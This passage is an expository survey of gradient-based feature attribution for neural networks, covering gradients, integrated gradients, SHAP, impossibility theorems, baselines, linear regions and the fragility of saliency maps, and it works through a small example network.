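This is gradient times input, one of the ways of reducing a token's gradient to a single number. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) derive it in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They multiply the image by a mask, which has one number per pixel, and differentiate the output with respect to the mask where every entry is 1. By the chain rule, the derivative for pixel i is x_i·∂f/∂x_i. Gradient times input is therefore also a rate of change, the rate at which the output changes as one input begins to fade towards zero.

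At (1, 1) the example network has the gradient (3, 1), so gradient times input is also (3, 1). Reducing x1 by 10%, to 0.9, lowers the output from 2 to 1.7, as the score of 3 predicts. But setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 2, not 3, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 3, not 1. The scores also add up to 4, while the output is 2, because near (1, 1) the network equals 3·x1 + x2 − 2 and the scores leave out the −2.

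Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, corrects the sum. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the change in the input:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i)·∫ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

As α rises, the point moves from the baseline to the input, and by the chain rule the output changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)·∂f/∂x_i. Integrating this rate gives both the total change in the output, f(x) − f(x′), and the sum of the scores, so the two are equal. This property is called completeness. For ReLU networks it requires only that the gradient exist at almost every point of the line.

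For the example network with baseline (0, 0), the line to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the weighted sums are z1 = 4α − 2 and z2 = −α. The first unit switches on halfway, and the second never does. The gradient is (0, 0) on the first half of the line and (3, 1) on the second, so the scores are (1.5, 0.5). They add up to 2, which is the increase in output from 0 at the baseline to 2 at (1, 1).

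In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points and averages the results. With five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the first unit is active at three, and the scores are (1.8, 0.6). Their sum of 2.4 shows that five points are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues value completeness partly because it allows this kind of check.

Completeness does not determine the scores, however. Moving the baseline to (1, 0) changes them to (0, 3), where x1 gets 0 because its value is the same at the baseline and the input. Even with a fixed baseline, complete methods can give different scores. SHAP, another widely used method, starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines SHAP so that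 it also averages over a distribution of baselines. With the single baseline (0, 0), the example network's outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, −1, 0 and 2. Switching x1 first changes the output by −1, and switching it second changes it by 2, so x1 scores 0.5. The corresponding changes for x2 are 0 and 3, so x2 scores 1.5.

| Score at (1, 1) | x1 | x2 | Sum | Output minus baseline output |
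|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP with baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the third and fourth rows, integrated gradients and SHAP use the same baseline and both account for the whole output, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders. The sensitivities at (1, 1) are unambiguous once the output and the units are fixed.

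### Two objections to the gradient

Fong and Vedaldi object that the gradient fails as a measure of importance even for a linear classifier. The classifier f(x) = w·x + b has the gradient w at every image, so its saliency map is the same for a photograph of a robin and one of an empty sky. Such a map, they argue, cannot show what is salient in either. They trace the problem to the use of arbitrary displacements of the image in the Taylor expansion, because the effect of a displacement on a linear classifier does not depend on the starting image. To find the regions that affect the output, they would rather study what happens when regions disappear. For a linear classifier, the fading mask gives the scores w_i·x_i, which vary from image to image. They suspect that a milder form of the same problem explains why the saliency maps of networks are diffuse and often bright where the picture shows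 nothing relevant.

The premise of this objection is correct, but the constant map correctly describes the model's sensitivity, because a linear model has the same slopes at every input. The gradient does not measure how much a pixel adds to the score of a particular image. A black pixel, whose value is zero, adds nothing however large its weight, but it has the same slope as a white pixel with that weight.

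The second objection concerns saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use this word for a function that flattens near the input, so that an input which built up the output now has almost no slope. A one-input example is

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input. Yet the whole output of 1 is due to x, since at x = 0 the output would be 0. Integrated gradients from zero average a slope of 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, and multiply by 2, which gives the full 1.

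Saturation is common in at least one large network. Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random photographs, scaled the brightness of each from zero to its actual value, and recorded the probability that the Inception classifier gave to the class it had chosen for the original. The curve flattened for every photograph, and for most of them at a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the hidden-layer activations flattened too, so the softmax is not the only cause. The researchers suspect that the slopes of important features flatten only after the network has learned to use those features.

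Sundararajan and colleagues also tested gradients on a photograph of a reflex camera, which Inception identified with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966, and even then most of the large gradients lay outside the camera. The researchers conclude that the gradient did not reflect the pixels' importance. In a larger test, they removed the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels, about a tenth of the image, from each of 150 photographs. The class probability fell more when integrated gradients supplied the scores than when the gradient did, although they warn that the altered images often look unnatural.

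But blacking out an area is a large change, and a gradient score measures how fast the output changes for small ones. In the one-input example, the slope of zero at x = 2 is correct, because moving x to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves the output at 1. A saliency map also makes saturation hard to see, because brightness shows only the relative size of the slopes, and even the brightest pixel can have a slope near zero.

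Both objections establish that the gradient does not measure contribution, but neither shows that it measures sensitivity incorrectly. The objections still matter, because someone who asks why the network classifies an image as a camera probably wants to know about contributions, and a saliency map of gradients may well mislead them.

### Why one score per input cannot do both

It would be convenient to have a single list of scores that described both the slopes and the output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that, in general, none exists. They work with piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU networks. Within one linear region, a set of inputs on which the same ReLU units are active, the network equals w·x + b for fixed w and b. Their result concerns two properties:

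- Weak dependence means that the scores are the same everywhere in a linear region and are determined by that region's w and b. The gradient has this property.
- Completeness, in a broader sense than the usual one, means that some fixed formula recovers the output from the scores and the input. The formula may be a sum, but need not be.

The proof counts parameters. A region of a network with D inputs has D slopes and one constant, which makes D + 1 numbers, while a list of scores has only D. If the scores depend on nothing else, two different regions' worth of parameters, (w, b) and (w′, b′), must lead to the same scores. A formula that sees only the scores and x then returns the same output for both networks. But w·x + b and w′·x + b′ can agree throughout a region only if w = w′ and b = b′, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. A similar argument covers completeness relative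 to a baseline. (The counting step takes for granted that the scores vary continuously with the parameters. Interleaving the digits of two numbers would pack them into one, but nobody could read the result as a score.)

In the example network, the missing number is the −2. The functions 3·x1 + x2 − 2 and 3·x1 + x2 + 5 have the same gradient, but their outputs differ by 7. However, if the network has no bias terms, the constants vanish and the slopes are enough to recover the output. If the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region, the constants cancel and the slopes are enough to recover the difference between their outputs.

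Complete methods must therefore give up weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The slopes are (3, 1) at all three points, but x2 ranks first at (1.5, 1.5), the inputs tie at (2, 2), and x1 ranks first at (4, 4). Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive. The scores would be wrong as measures of sensitivity, but they are reasonable as contributions, because the closer the point is to the baseline, the larger the share of its output that built up where x2 had the steeper slope.

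They propose to lift the restriction to D scores. For a ReLU network with biases b, they show that

f(x) = ∇_x f(x)·x + ∇_b f(x)·b,

where the second gradient consists of the slopes of the output with respect to the biases. The proof treats each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Without biases, multiplying the input of a ReLU network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and for such functions the gradient times the input equals the output. In the example network at (1, 1), the first unit's bias is −2 and the output has a slope of 1 with respect to it, so the equation reads 4 − 2 = 2. In the saturated example, the input gets 0 and the constant in front gets the full 1.

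This full-gradient representation has both properties and needs no baseline, but it requires a score for every bias in the network, and a bias is not an input feature such as a pixel or a word. To draw a picture, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the bias terms of convolutional layers, which have a position in the image, into a single map called FullGrad. This map has one score per pixel, so the impossibility result applies to it, as they acknowledge.

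### Shifting the encoding of the input

Contributions also depend on the arbitrary choice of which number stands for black. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and built a second network for the same images encoded from −1 to 0. The second network has the same weights, but each first-layer bias b becomes b − w·m, where m is the amount added to the input. This cancels the shift, because w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b, so the two networks have the same output and gradients for every image.

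Gradient times input changes completely. In the first encoding, the black background has the value 0, so only the strokes of the digit can receive a nonzero score. In the second, the white strokes have the value 0, so only the background can receive one. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline also change, because zero represents a black image in one encoding and a white image in the other.

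The example network shows the same effect if u = x1 − 1 replaces x1. The point (1, 1) becomes (0, 1), where the output is still 2 and the gradient is still (3, 1). But gradient times input changes from (3, 1) to (0, 1). Integrated gradients with a zero baseline change from (1.5, 0.5) to (0, 3), because the baseline is now the old point (1, 0).

When Kindermans and colleagues used a uniform image of the data's lowest pixel value as the baseline, integrated gradients gave the same map in both encodings. When they added a checkerboard pattern to every image, even this baseline failed to keep the map the same, and the pattern appeared in it. They also used a hand-drawn cat to construct a shift that would produce a map of their choosing. Such a shift is easy to find for gradient times input, because one can solve for the shift that gives the desired score wherever the slope is not zero.

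Kindermans and colleagues propose that every reliable method should be invariant to such shifts. Integrated gradients are invariant if the baseline shifts along with the images, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. They fail when a rule sets the baseline by its numbers, such as "all zeros", instead of by what it depicts. A contribution is therefore incomplete without a description of the baseline as an image, a patient or a flat. Gradient times input also has a baseline, but its formula doesn't show it.

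### Linear and nearly linear models

There is a setting in which most of these disagreements disappear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, ask what follows from three popular axioms. The first is completeness for a fixed baseline x′. The second requires that an input which never affects the output get a score of zero. The third, linearity, requires that the scores for a sum of two models be the sums of their scores, and that scaling a model scale its scores. The derivation has three steps:

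1. If a function g depends on input j alone, every other input scores zero, so by completeness input j receives all of g(x_j) − g(x′_j).
2. A Taylor expansion around any point x_0 writes a smooth model as a constant, plus terms of the form ∂f/∂x_j(x_0)·x_j, plus a remainder R. Each of the linear terms depends on one input only.
3. By linearity, the score of input j is therefore ∂f/∂x_j(x_0)·(x_j − x′_j) plus whatever score the method assigns to it for R.

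Every method that satisfies the axioms therefore includes gradient times input, with the baseline subtracted, as a term in its scores. For a linear model, the remainder R is zero, so the scores equal this term. For other models with inputs between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the norm of the vector of remainder scores by L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of inputs, M is the model's largest curvature (measured by the norm of its matrix of second derivatives), and L limits how much the method's scores can change when the model's outputs change. They take this as a sign that the axioms are too restrictive, and their own framework keeps only linearity.

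The bound has limited value for networks because it grows with the number of inputs and a ReLU network has no finite curvature at its kinks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the kinks slightly, but M grows as the amount of smoothing decreases. The example network shows how far attributions that satisfy the same axioms can differ, with integrated gradients of (1.5, 0.5) and SHAP values of (0.5, 1.5).

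Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, use the linear case to check their software. They split the internal activations of the language model GPT-2 Small into 32,768 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then trained probes, small classifiers that use these features to predict whether a film review is positive. For the linear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input are algebraically identical when measured from the same baseline. For a probe with one hidden layer, the rank correlations between the methods fell to between 0.42 and 0.80.

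They then compared the scores with the effects of an intervention. For each of 116 features, they increased the feature's activation inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table gives the rank correlations for the linear probe.

| Score on the linear probe | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its signed value |
|---|---|---|
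| Weight (the gradient) | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Contribution (SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input) | 0.256 | −0.054 |

Of these four, only the 0.410 and the 0.256 were statistically significant. The pattern is consistent with the distinction between sensitivity and contribution. The sign of the slope determines whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output, while the sign of a contribution also depends on whether the feature is above or below its baseline. The other column is probably explained by Xie and Al-Moubayed making larger changes to features that usually have larger activations, since contributions reflect the size of activations and weights do not. The evidence is indirect, though, because the scores describe the probe, while the effects occurred in GPT-2. With the hidden-layer probe, no method predicted the direction of the effects.

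### Inferring local behaviour from contributions

Many people read a contribution as a slope, taking a positive score to mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that the input makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues investigate whether such inferences can be reliable, with two uses in mind. In algorithmic recourse, a person wants to know which way to change a feature, such as a credit score, to get a better decision. In the search for spurious features, an analyst wants to know whether the output responds to something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

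Bilodeau and colleagues treat the inference as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with feature j within a distance δ of its current value, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the scores and uses a rule, possibly a randomized one, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is the probability that it retains the null hypothesis when the null hypothesis is true. Its power, which they call sensitivity in the statistical sense, is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Each is the lowest such probability across all models that satisfy the relevant hypothesis. A user who ignores the scores and rejects with probability t has a specificity of 1 − t and a power of t, so the two add up to 1.

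Their main result, Theorem 3.3, states that for any complete and linear method and any rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − power.

Therefore, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score its own function would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem also assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the interval of interest, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

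A pair of one-input models shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 3, and compare

f_A(x) = x and f_B(x) = 2x − 3·max(0, x − 2).

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, so every complete method gives x the score 3 in both. But at x = 3, f_A has slope 1 and f_B has slope −1. A rule that uses only this score must reject with the same probability h in both cases, so its specificity is at most 1 − h and its power at most h. The general proof constructs such pairs for any two behaviours. It keeps the desired behaviour inside the interval and adds a straight piece outside it, with the slope chosen so that the average output over the baseline produces the desired score. For every combination of local behaviour and score, there are infinitely many models that have both.

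The theorem strengthens Srinivas and Fleuret's result by implying that a complete and linear method cannot even come close to weak dependence, because its scores would then reveal something about the slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and others concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The values alone do not support this conclusion. It may still be true, since the theorem concerns what the scores can guarantee across a class of models, and a particular trained model may behave much better than the worst case.

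Propositions 3.5 and 3.6 compare the gradient with complete and linear methods on the most local task, distinguishing models whose output changes by at most δε/2 within a distance δ of the input from those whose output changes by more than δε. A test based on the gradient achieves a specificity and a power of 1 if δ is small enough (Proposition 3.5), but complete and linear methods do no better than guessing however small δ is (Proposition 3.6). The models f_A and f_B show why, since shrinking the interval around 3 changes neither their slopes nor the score they share.

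The proof of Proposition 3.5 takes δ from the definition of the derivative, which gives a suitable δ for each model but not one δ that works for all of them. A model can be flat for the first tenth of the distance and steep after that, and still have the same gradient as a constant model. The guarantee therefore holds only for a given network once δ is small enough for that network, or for a class of models with a common limit on how quickly their slopes change.

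Proposition 3.10 replaces the worst case with an average over models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the slope is n·a − 1, which is positive if a exceeds 1/n. The proof gives the score at that point as a·(1 − E[Xⁿ]) − 1, where E[Xⁿ] is the average of Xⁿ over the baseline and lies between 1/2 and 1. The score is therefore positive only if a exceeds 1/(1 − E[Xⁿ]), which is greater than 2. For every a strictly between 1/2 and 2, the slope is positive but the score is negative. This range has a probability of about 0.286, so the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time.

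This calculation leaves out the average of X itself, so it is valid only for baselines with a mean of zero, such as one that takes the values 0.9 and −0.9 equally often. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.9, the score is 0.19·a − 0.1, and its sign differs from the slope's less than 1% of the time. With a nearby baseline, the score is close to the slope times a short step, so the contribution behaves like a slope.

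As an alternative to scores, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Suppose that the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and that the user wants to know whether it is zero throughout an interval of length δ or reaches at least ε somewhere. An output that reaches ε cannot return to zero at once, so it differs from zero over a stretch of some minimum width, and random queries will eventually land there. With n queries, their test has a specificity of 1 and a power of

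1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the expression in brackets is 0.6, and five queries give a power of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark and the same values, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries.

### Experiments on tables and images

Trained networks may be easier to interpret than the networks constructed in a proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and selected 20 test examples. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, using 20 evenly spaced values, and recorded the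 outputs. For images, they did this with a sample of ten pixels.

The researchers used these outputs to determine the correct answers. For recourse, they asked whether increasing the feature gave a higher average output than decreasing it. For spurious features, they asked whether the output varied more than in 80% of a set of comparison cases. They then tried to predict the answers by applying 40 thresholds to the scores, using the signed score for recourse and its absolute value for spurious features.

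SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. For integrated gradients, a baseline of the features' minimum values generally did better than a baseline of zeros, but both were often close to guessing. On the tabular data, gradients sometimes did much better than guessing, as did SmoothGrad and LIME, two methods that summarise a neighbourhood. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

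Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that the networks for tabular data are simpler, so a slope remains informative over a longer distance. The poor result on images is still surprising, because changing one pixel changes an image very little, and the outcome was similar when they reduced the size of the change from 10% to 1%. Rounding may be partly responsible. They report that the output often did not change when they made even smaller changes, and no score can predict the sign of true effects that are close to the limits of numerical precision. The experiments therefore support the claim that contributions are poor substitutes for slopes, at least for tabular data. They also show that a correct slope at a point can be of little use for predicting the effect of a change of realistic size.

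### A linear formula that is exact at one point

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) presents a case in which sensitivity and contribution are easy to confuse. A language model turns the embeddings of its input tokens into an output vector, from which it predicts the next token. The Jacobian contains the partial derivative of each number in that vector with respect to each number in the embeddings. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the embeddings does not reproduce the output, so Golden changes how the derivatives are computed to make the product match it.

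The method works because the non-linear steps in many language models multiply an input by a factor that itself depends on the input. A normalisation layer divides its input by a measure of the input's size. The activation function Swish computes x·sigmoid(x). An attention layer forms weighted sums of vectors from different tokens, with weights that come from a softmax. Golden runs the model as usual, but during differentiation he treats these factors as constants, fixed at their values for the given text. The remaining computation is linear, and most of these models have no bias terms, which the Jacobian would omit. Multiplying this "detached" Jacobian by the embeddings reproduces the output vector with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic. Golden applied the method to six families of models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3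 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters.

Golden states that the reconstruction, despite its error of one in a million, holds only at the given input and not in its neighbourhood. A single Swish function illustrates this. At x = 2 the frozen factor is sigmoid(2) = 0.881, and 0.881·2 gives the output, 1.762. The true slope is 1.091, because the factor also rises with x. At x = 2.1 the actual output is 1.871, which the true slope predicts to three decimals, while the frozen factor predicts 1.850. With a normalisation layer, the true slope can even be zero when the frozen factor is not. For example, dividing a positive number by its own size always gives 1, so the output doesn't change with x, but the frozen factor at x = 2 is 0.5.

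The tiny error therefore comes from algebra and rounding, and is not evidence about the network's behavior at nearby inputs. Freezing the factors divides the output among the embeddings. The products are therefore contributions relative to a baseline of zero, and the entries of the detached Jacobian are not sensitivities.

Contributions that add up exactly to the output can still be divided among the inputs in more than one way. The function x1·x2 has the value 6 at (2, 3). Freezing x1 gives x2 a slope of 2 and all of the 6, while freezing x2 gives all of it to x1. Golden makes this kind of choice for attention when he freezes the attention weights and differentiates only the vectors they combine. A token whose only role in a layer is to shift attention from one word to another would receive no credit there, even if replacing it would change the model's prediction.

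## How far from the input a gradient stays accurate

A gradient computed at one input may stay accurate over a long distance or a very short one. In the example network, the gradient (3, 1) at the input (1, 1) is exact until a hidden unit switches on or off. For ReLU networks, a simple formula gives the shortest distance at which this can happen.

### The edge of a linear region

An activation pattern is the set of ReLU units that are active at an input. While the pattern stays the same, each ReLU multiplies its weighted sum by a fixed 1 or 0, so the layers combine into one linear function, w·x + b. The inputs that share the pattern form a linear region, and the gradient equals w everywhere in it.

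Within the region, the weighted sum z_j that enters any hidden unit, however deep, is also a linear function of the input. The unit switches where z_j reaches zero, which happens on a flat surface (with two inputs, a straight line). Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, use this to measure the distance from an input to the edge. Moving straight towards the surface changes z_j by ‖∇z_j‖ per unit of distance, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, so the surface lies at a distance of

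|z_j| / ‖∇z_j‖.

The distance to the edge of the region is the smallest of these distances over all hidden units. A deep unit's surface can bend where an earlier unit switches, but an input moved that far has left the region.

At (1, 1), the first unit has z1 = 2 and the gradient (3, 1), whose length is √10, so its boundary is 2/√10 ≈ 0.63 away. The second unit has z2 = −1 and the gradient (1, −2), so its boundary is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 away, at the point (1.2, 0.6). The gradient of the output is therefore exact for every step shorter than 1/√5.

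Most directions allow a longer step. With x2 held at 1, x1 can rise by 1 or fall by 0.67 before a unit switches. With x1 held at 1, x2 can fall by 0.5 or rise without limit. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives a version of the formula for other measures of step size. If step size is measured as the largest change in any single input, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the entries in ∇z_j. The limit at (1, 1) is then 1/3, because raising x1 by 1/3 and lowering x2 by 1/3 brings z2 to zero.

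### Predictions beyond the edge

Raising x1 by 2 takes the example network from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Extrapolating from the gradient gives an output of 2 + 3·2 = 8, but the network's output is 6. The second unit switches on at x1 = 2, where the output is 5, and from there the slope is 1 instead of 3. The error of 2 is the change in slope, 2, times the distance past that point, 1. At (3, 1) the gradient is (1, 5), which reverses the ranking of the inputs.

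A ReLU network's output is continuous, so the linear functions of two neighbouring regions agree along their shared edge. Just past the edge, at x1 = 2.1, the gradient from (1, 1) predicts 5.3 and the network gives 5.1. The error in the predicted output grows gradually past the edge, but the gradient changes to (1, 5) immediately.

A gradient can stay fairly accurate even along a path that crosses many edges. Suppose a ReLU network with one input joins the points of the curve x² at x = 3, 3.01, 3.02 and so on with straight lines, so its regions are only 0.01 wide. The slope at 3.005 is 6.01, and extending that line to 3.1 gives 9.601, while the network's output there is 9.61. The path crosses nine edges, but the error is only 0.009 because the slope changes by just 0.02 at each edge.

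The general formula for the error adds up the changes in the gradient along the step h from a:

f(a + h) − f(a) − ∇f(a)·h = ∫ [∇f(a + t·h) − ∇f(a)]·h dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

Changes in the gradient at right angles to the step add no error to the approximation, and changes in opposite directions can cancel. So although the gradient is exact within a linear region, the region's size doesn't determine how far the gradient remains a good approximation.

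### Curvature in smooth networks

Many recent networks use smooth activation functions, such as Swish, in place of the ReLU. Their slopes drift continuously, so in general the gradient is exact only at the point itself. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖.

L is called the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. In the formula for the error, the bracket then has a length of at most L·t·‖h‖, and t averages 1/2 along the path, so

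|f(a + h) − f(a) − ∇f(a)·h| ≤ (L/2)·‖h‖².

For f(x) = x², the derivative is 2x and L is 2. The error for a step of 0.1 is therefore at most 0.01, which equals the difference between 9.61 and 9.6 in the earlier example.

L is an upper limit on the curvature of the function. The Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives, describes the curvature at a particular point. For a short step h, the gradient changes by about H·h, and the linear prediction of the output is off by about ½·hᵀHh. As the step gets shorter, the change in the gradient shrinks in proportion to the step's length, and the prediction error shrinks with the square of the length.

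The ranking of inputs by gradient can change over a distance at which the original gradient still predicts the output well. For example, the function f(x1, x2) = x1 + 500·x2² has the gradient (1, 0) at (0, 0), so x2 appears irrelevant. At (0, 0.005) the gradient is (1, 5), and x2 ranks first. But the output has risen only from 0 to 0.0125, so the original gradient's prediction of no change is still nearly right.

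### The size of linear regions in trained networks

Lee and colleagues measured the regions of a four-layer network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. With ordinary training, the median test image was 0.0006 from the edge of its region. They also computed how much any single pixel's value can change, in either direction, before the image leaves its region. The median was 0.0053. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, this is little more than one of the 255 steps between black and white. No two of the 10,000 test images shared a region.

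To enlarge the regions, one can raise |z_j| or lower ‖∇z_j‖ in the formula for the distance. Lee and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that does both, by averaging the following quantity over the hidden units:

‖∇z_j‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z_j|).

The constant C sets the weight of the second part. The table compares ordinary training with two versions of the penalty.

| Training | Accuracy | Median distance to the edge | Median safe change to any one pixel | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
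|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0053 | 10,000 |
| Penalty with C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.0530 | 9,986 |
| Penalty with C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.1593 | 8,523 |

The amount a pixel could change while the gradient stayed accurate grew tenfold with no visible loss of accuracy in the network, and thirtyfold with a loss of one percentage point. In the network with the largest regions, some images of different but similar-looking digits, such as 1 and 7, fell into the same region. Lee and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a recurrent network that identifies speakers. Its median distance rose from 0.00006 to 0.0002 at the same accuracy, and to 0.0012 with a loss of one percentage point.

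The method was much less effective on a large image classifier, an 18-layer network trained on photographs in 256 classes. Computing the distances took too much memory, so Lee and colleagues compared gradients at random points near each photograph. The penalty reduced the median change in the gradient by about 6%, from 777 to 732, while accuracy stayed at about 81%.

Croce and colleagues wanted to guarantee that no small change to an image could alter its predicted class. Such a guarantee is easy to compute within a linear region, but they found the regions of normally trained networks too small for it to be useful. They added a training penalty that pushes both the edge of the region and the class boundary away from each training image. They report how often the class boundary is closer to an image than the edge of the region is, in which case the gradients at that image give the exact smallest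 change that alters its class. The figures below are for networks with one hidden layer.

| Dataset | Images with the class boundary closer, ordinary training | With the penalty | Test error, ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02% | 0.20% | 1.59% | 1.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.37% | 11.22% | 9.61% | 10.22% |
| German traffic signs | 1.12% | 99.97% | 12.27% | 11.15% |

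In an ordinary network, an image almost always leaves its linear region before its class changes. The penalty changed this for traffic signs, but with convolutional networks, fewer than 0.1% of images changed class before leaving their region on all three datasets. The penalty also reduced accuracy more on harder problems. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues report that the test error rose from 24.63% to 34.61% in one set of experiments and from 23.31% to 40.92% in another. Some of that increase comes from moving the class boundary, so these figures overstate how much accuracy is lost by enlarging the linear regions alone.

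### Shattered gradients

Even when regions are small, a gradient stays roughly accurate in nearby regions if the slope barely changes from one to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) investigated how much slopes change in networks with random initial weights. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2 in their simplest networks, which took a single number as input and had 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. Slopes at neighbouring inputs were similar in networks with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers they looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

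The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output that run through active units. Balduzzi and colleagues consider two inputs that each activate half the units in every layer, with a quarter of the units active for both. Only half of the units active for one input are also active for the other, so each additional layer halves the share of paths the two inputs have in common. After L layers, the correlation between their gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

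This result applies to inputs whose activation patterns overlap only by chance, but the patterns of two nearly identical images overlap much more. If 99% of the active units in each layer stay active, the same calculation gives a correlation between the gradients that is still about 0.6 after 50 layers. The theorem therefore shows that gradients at separate data points can be almost unrelated, but it doesn't show how far from an input its gradient stays useful.

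Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduce the problem. When they are combined with batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each layer's output by 0.1 before adding the input. Their analysis covers only untrained networks, and they expect training to reduce shattering.

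A shattered gradient is still correct. It gives the exact slope within its own region, but it says almost nothing about the slopes elsewhere.

### Changing the map without changing the prediction

In trained image classifiers, the map can change even when a person sees no difference in the image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a standard classifier labelled correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 brightness levels. The labels did not change, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000. Changes designed to disrupt the map had a much larger effect, and in one example moved its focus from a lorry to a cloud above it.

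Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, 2018) found a similar instability when they added noise to images of digits. The predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs around an input, was affected most, so the problem is not limited to gradients.

A change of 8 levels is tiny for one pixel, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but making it to all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image gives a step with a length of about 12. That is long compared with the distances Lee and colleagues measured, although their network was much smaller and the two scales are not directly comparable.

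Ghorbani and colleagues also explain the instability by the number of inputs. They consider a score g(w·x), where g is a smooth function, and change each input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. Each gradient score then changes by a relative amount of about

ε·(|w_1| + … + |w_n|)·g″/g′.

The sum of the absolute weights can grow with the number of inputs even when the length of w stays fixed. But in this model every input's score changes by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the network has at least two hidden units that depend on the inputs in different ways, as the example network does.

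The labels can stay the same because the changes that affect the gradient most are often not those that affect the output most. For each of 1,024 photographs, Lee and colleagues searched for the small change that distorted the gradient most. In an ordinarily trained network, only 42 of the changed photographs received a different label.

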